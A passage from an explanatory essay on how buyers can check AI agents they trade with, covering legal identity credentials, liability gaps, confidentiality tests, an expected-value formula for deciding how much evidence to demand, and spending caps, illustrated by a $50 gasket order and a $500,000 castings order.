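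**Recourse and liability** are more vulnerable to the objection. Chan and colleagues compare binding an agent to a legal identity with checking the identity of ridesharing drivers, which reassures passengers worried about their safety. But a company with almost no assets can hold a valid legal identity credential, and a buyer that wins a lawsuit against it may recover nothing. The law is also unsettled. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. A buyer that wants to be able to recover its money should therefore look for a dedicated source of payment, such as a deposit held by a third party or an insurance policy it can claim on itself.

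Excluding agents without safeguards works only if the test distinguishes good agents from bad ones, since a lax test can leave certified agents riskier than the average agent. Buyers can reduce this danger by treating the credential as a minimum requirement. The purchasing agent would refuse to send drawings without a confidentiality test, but a valid test would only let it move on to the next check.

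**Developers have an incentive to add safeguards**, but they will mainly improve whatever the test measures. The castings firm has no commercial reason to protect attached files if buyers ask only for "a confidentiality test", but it will have one if enough buyers refuse a test that leaves those files out.

Sometimes the buyer needs no credential because it can check the work itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of running software to verify code that an agent has written. The manufacturer can likewise measure the castings when they arrive and pay the balance afterwards. But inspection can't undo the leak of a drawing, so the manufacturer should demand the best evidence on confidentiality.

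### How much evidence to demand

A verifier can match its demands to the deal in five steps:

1. Estimate the most it could lose if the agent misbehaves, including the value of any secrets.
2. Reduce that amount by changing the terms, for example by paying on delivery or sending less information.
3. For each remaining risk, choose evidence that bears on it and costs less than the loss it should prevent.
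4. Have fixed code check the evidence before any step that nobody can undo, and refuse if something is missing.
5. Keep the signed messages and credentials in case of a dispute.

For the third step, a simple formula gives a rough limit on what a piece of evidence is worth:

**value of evidence = amount at risk × reduction in the probability of losing it**

Suppose a check reduces the risk of fraud from 4% to 1%. For a $50 order, it saves at most $1.50 on average. That justifies checking a few signatures, which costs almost nothing, but not five minutes of an employee's time. For a $500,000 order with a 30% deposit, $150,000 is at risk, so the same reduction is worth $4,500.

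| | $50 order for gaskets | $500,000 order for castings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | $50 | $150,000 deposit; confidential drawings |
| Terms | Pay by a method that allows refunds | A third party holds the deposit until delivery |
| Identity | The marketplace knows the seller | Legal identity credential; an employee calls the number in the company register |
| Authority | The seller's signed offer | A new credential or a director's signature, because the sales agent's limit is €100,000 |
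| Software | No evidence needed | Evidence that the tested release is running |
| Test | None | A recent outside test covering attached files and the agents that will share them |
| Approval | Automatic | A manager approves before any money or drawings leave |

The drawings need separate treatment because no third party can make them secret again after a leak. If they are worth $200,000 to a competitor, and a better test would reduce the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, the test is worth up to $3,000 to the manufacturer. If the castings firm won't provide one, the manufacturer could send only the drawings for a single part or choose another foundry.

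The formula also understates the danger of a loss that would bankrupt the buyer. A small company that couldn't survive losing $150,000 should refuse even a 0.5% chance of that loss.

The rule for small orders needs a limit on total spending. A purchasing agent that each month places 10,000 orders of $50 spends $500,000, and a fraudster who gets past the light checks once can do so thousands of times. The manufacturer could let the agent spend up to $1,000 a month with any new supplier and $5,000 with all new suppliers together, and require the stronger checks above either limit.
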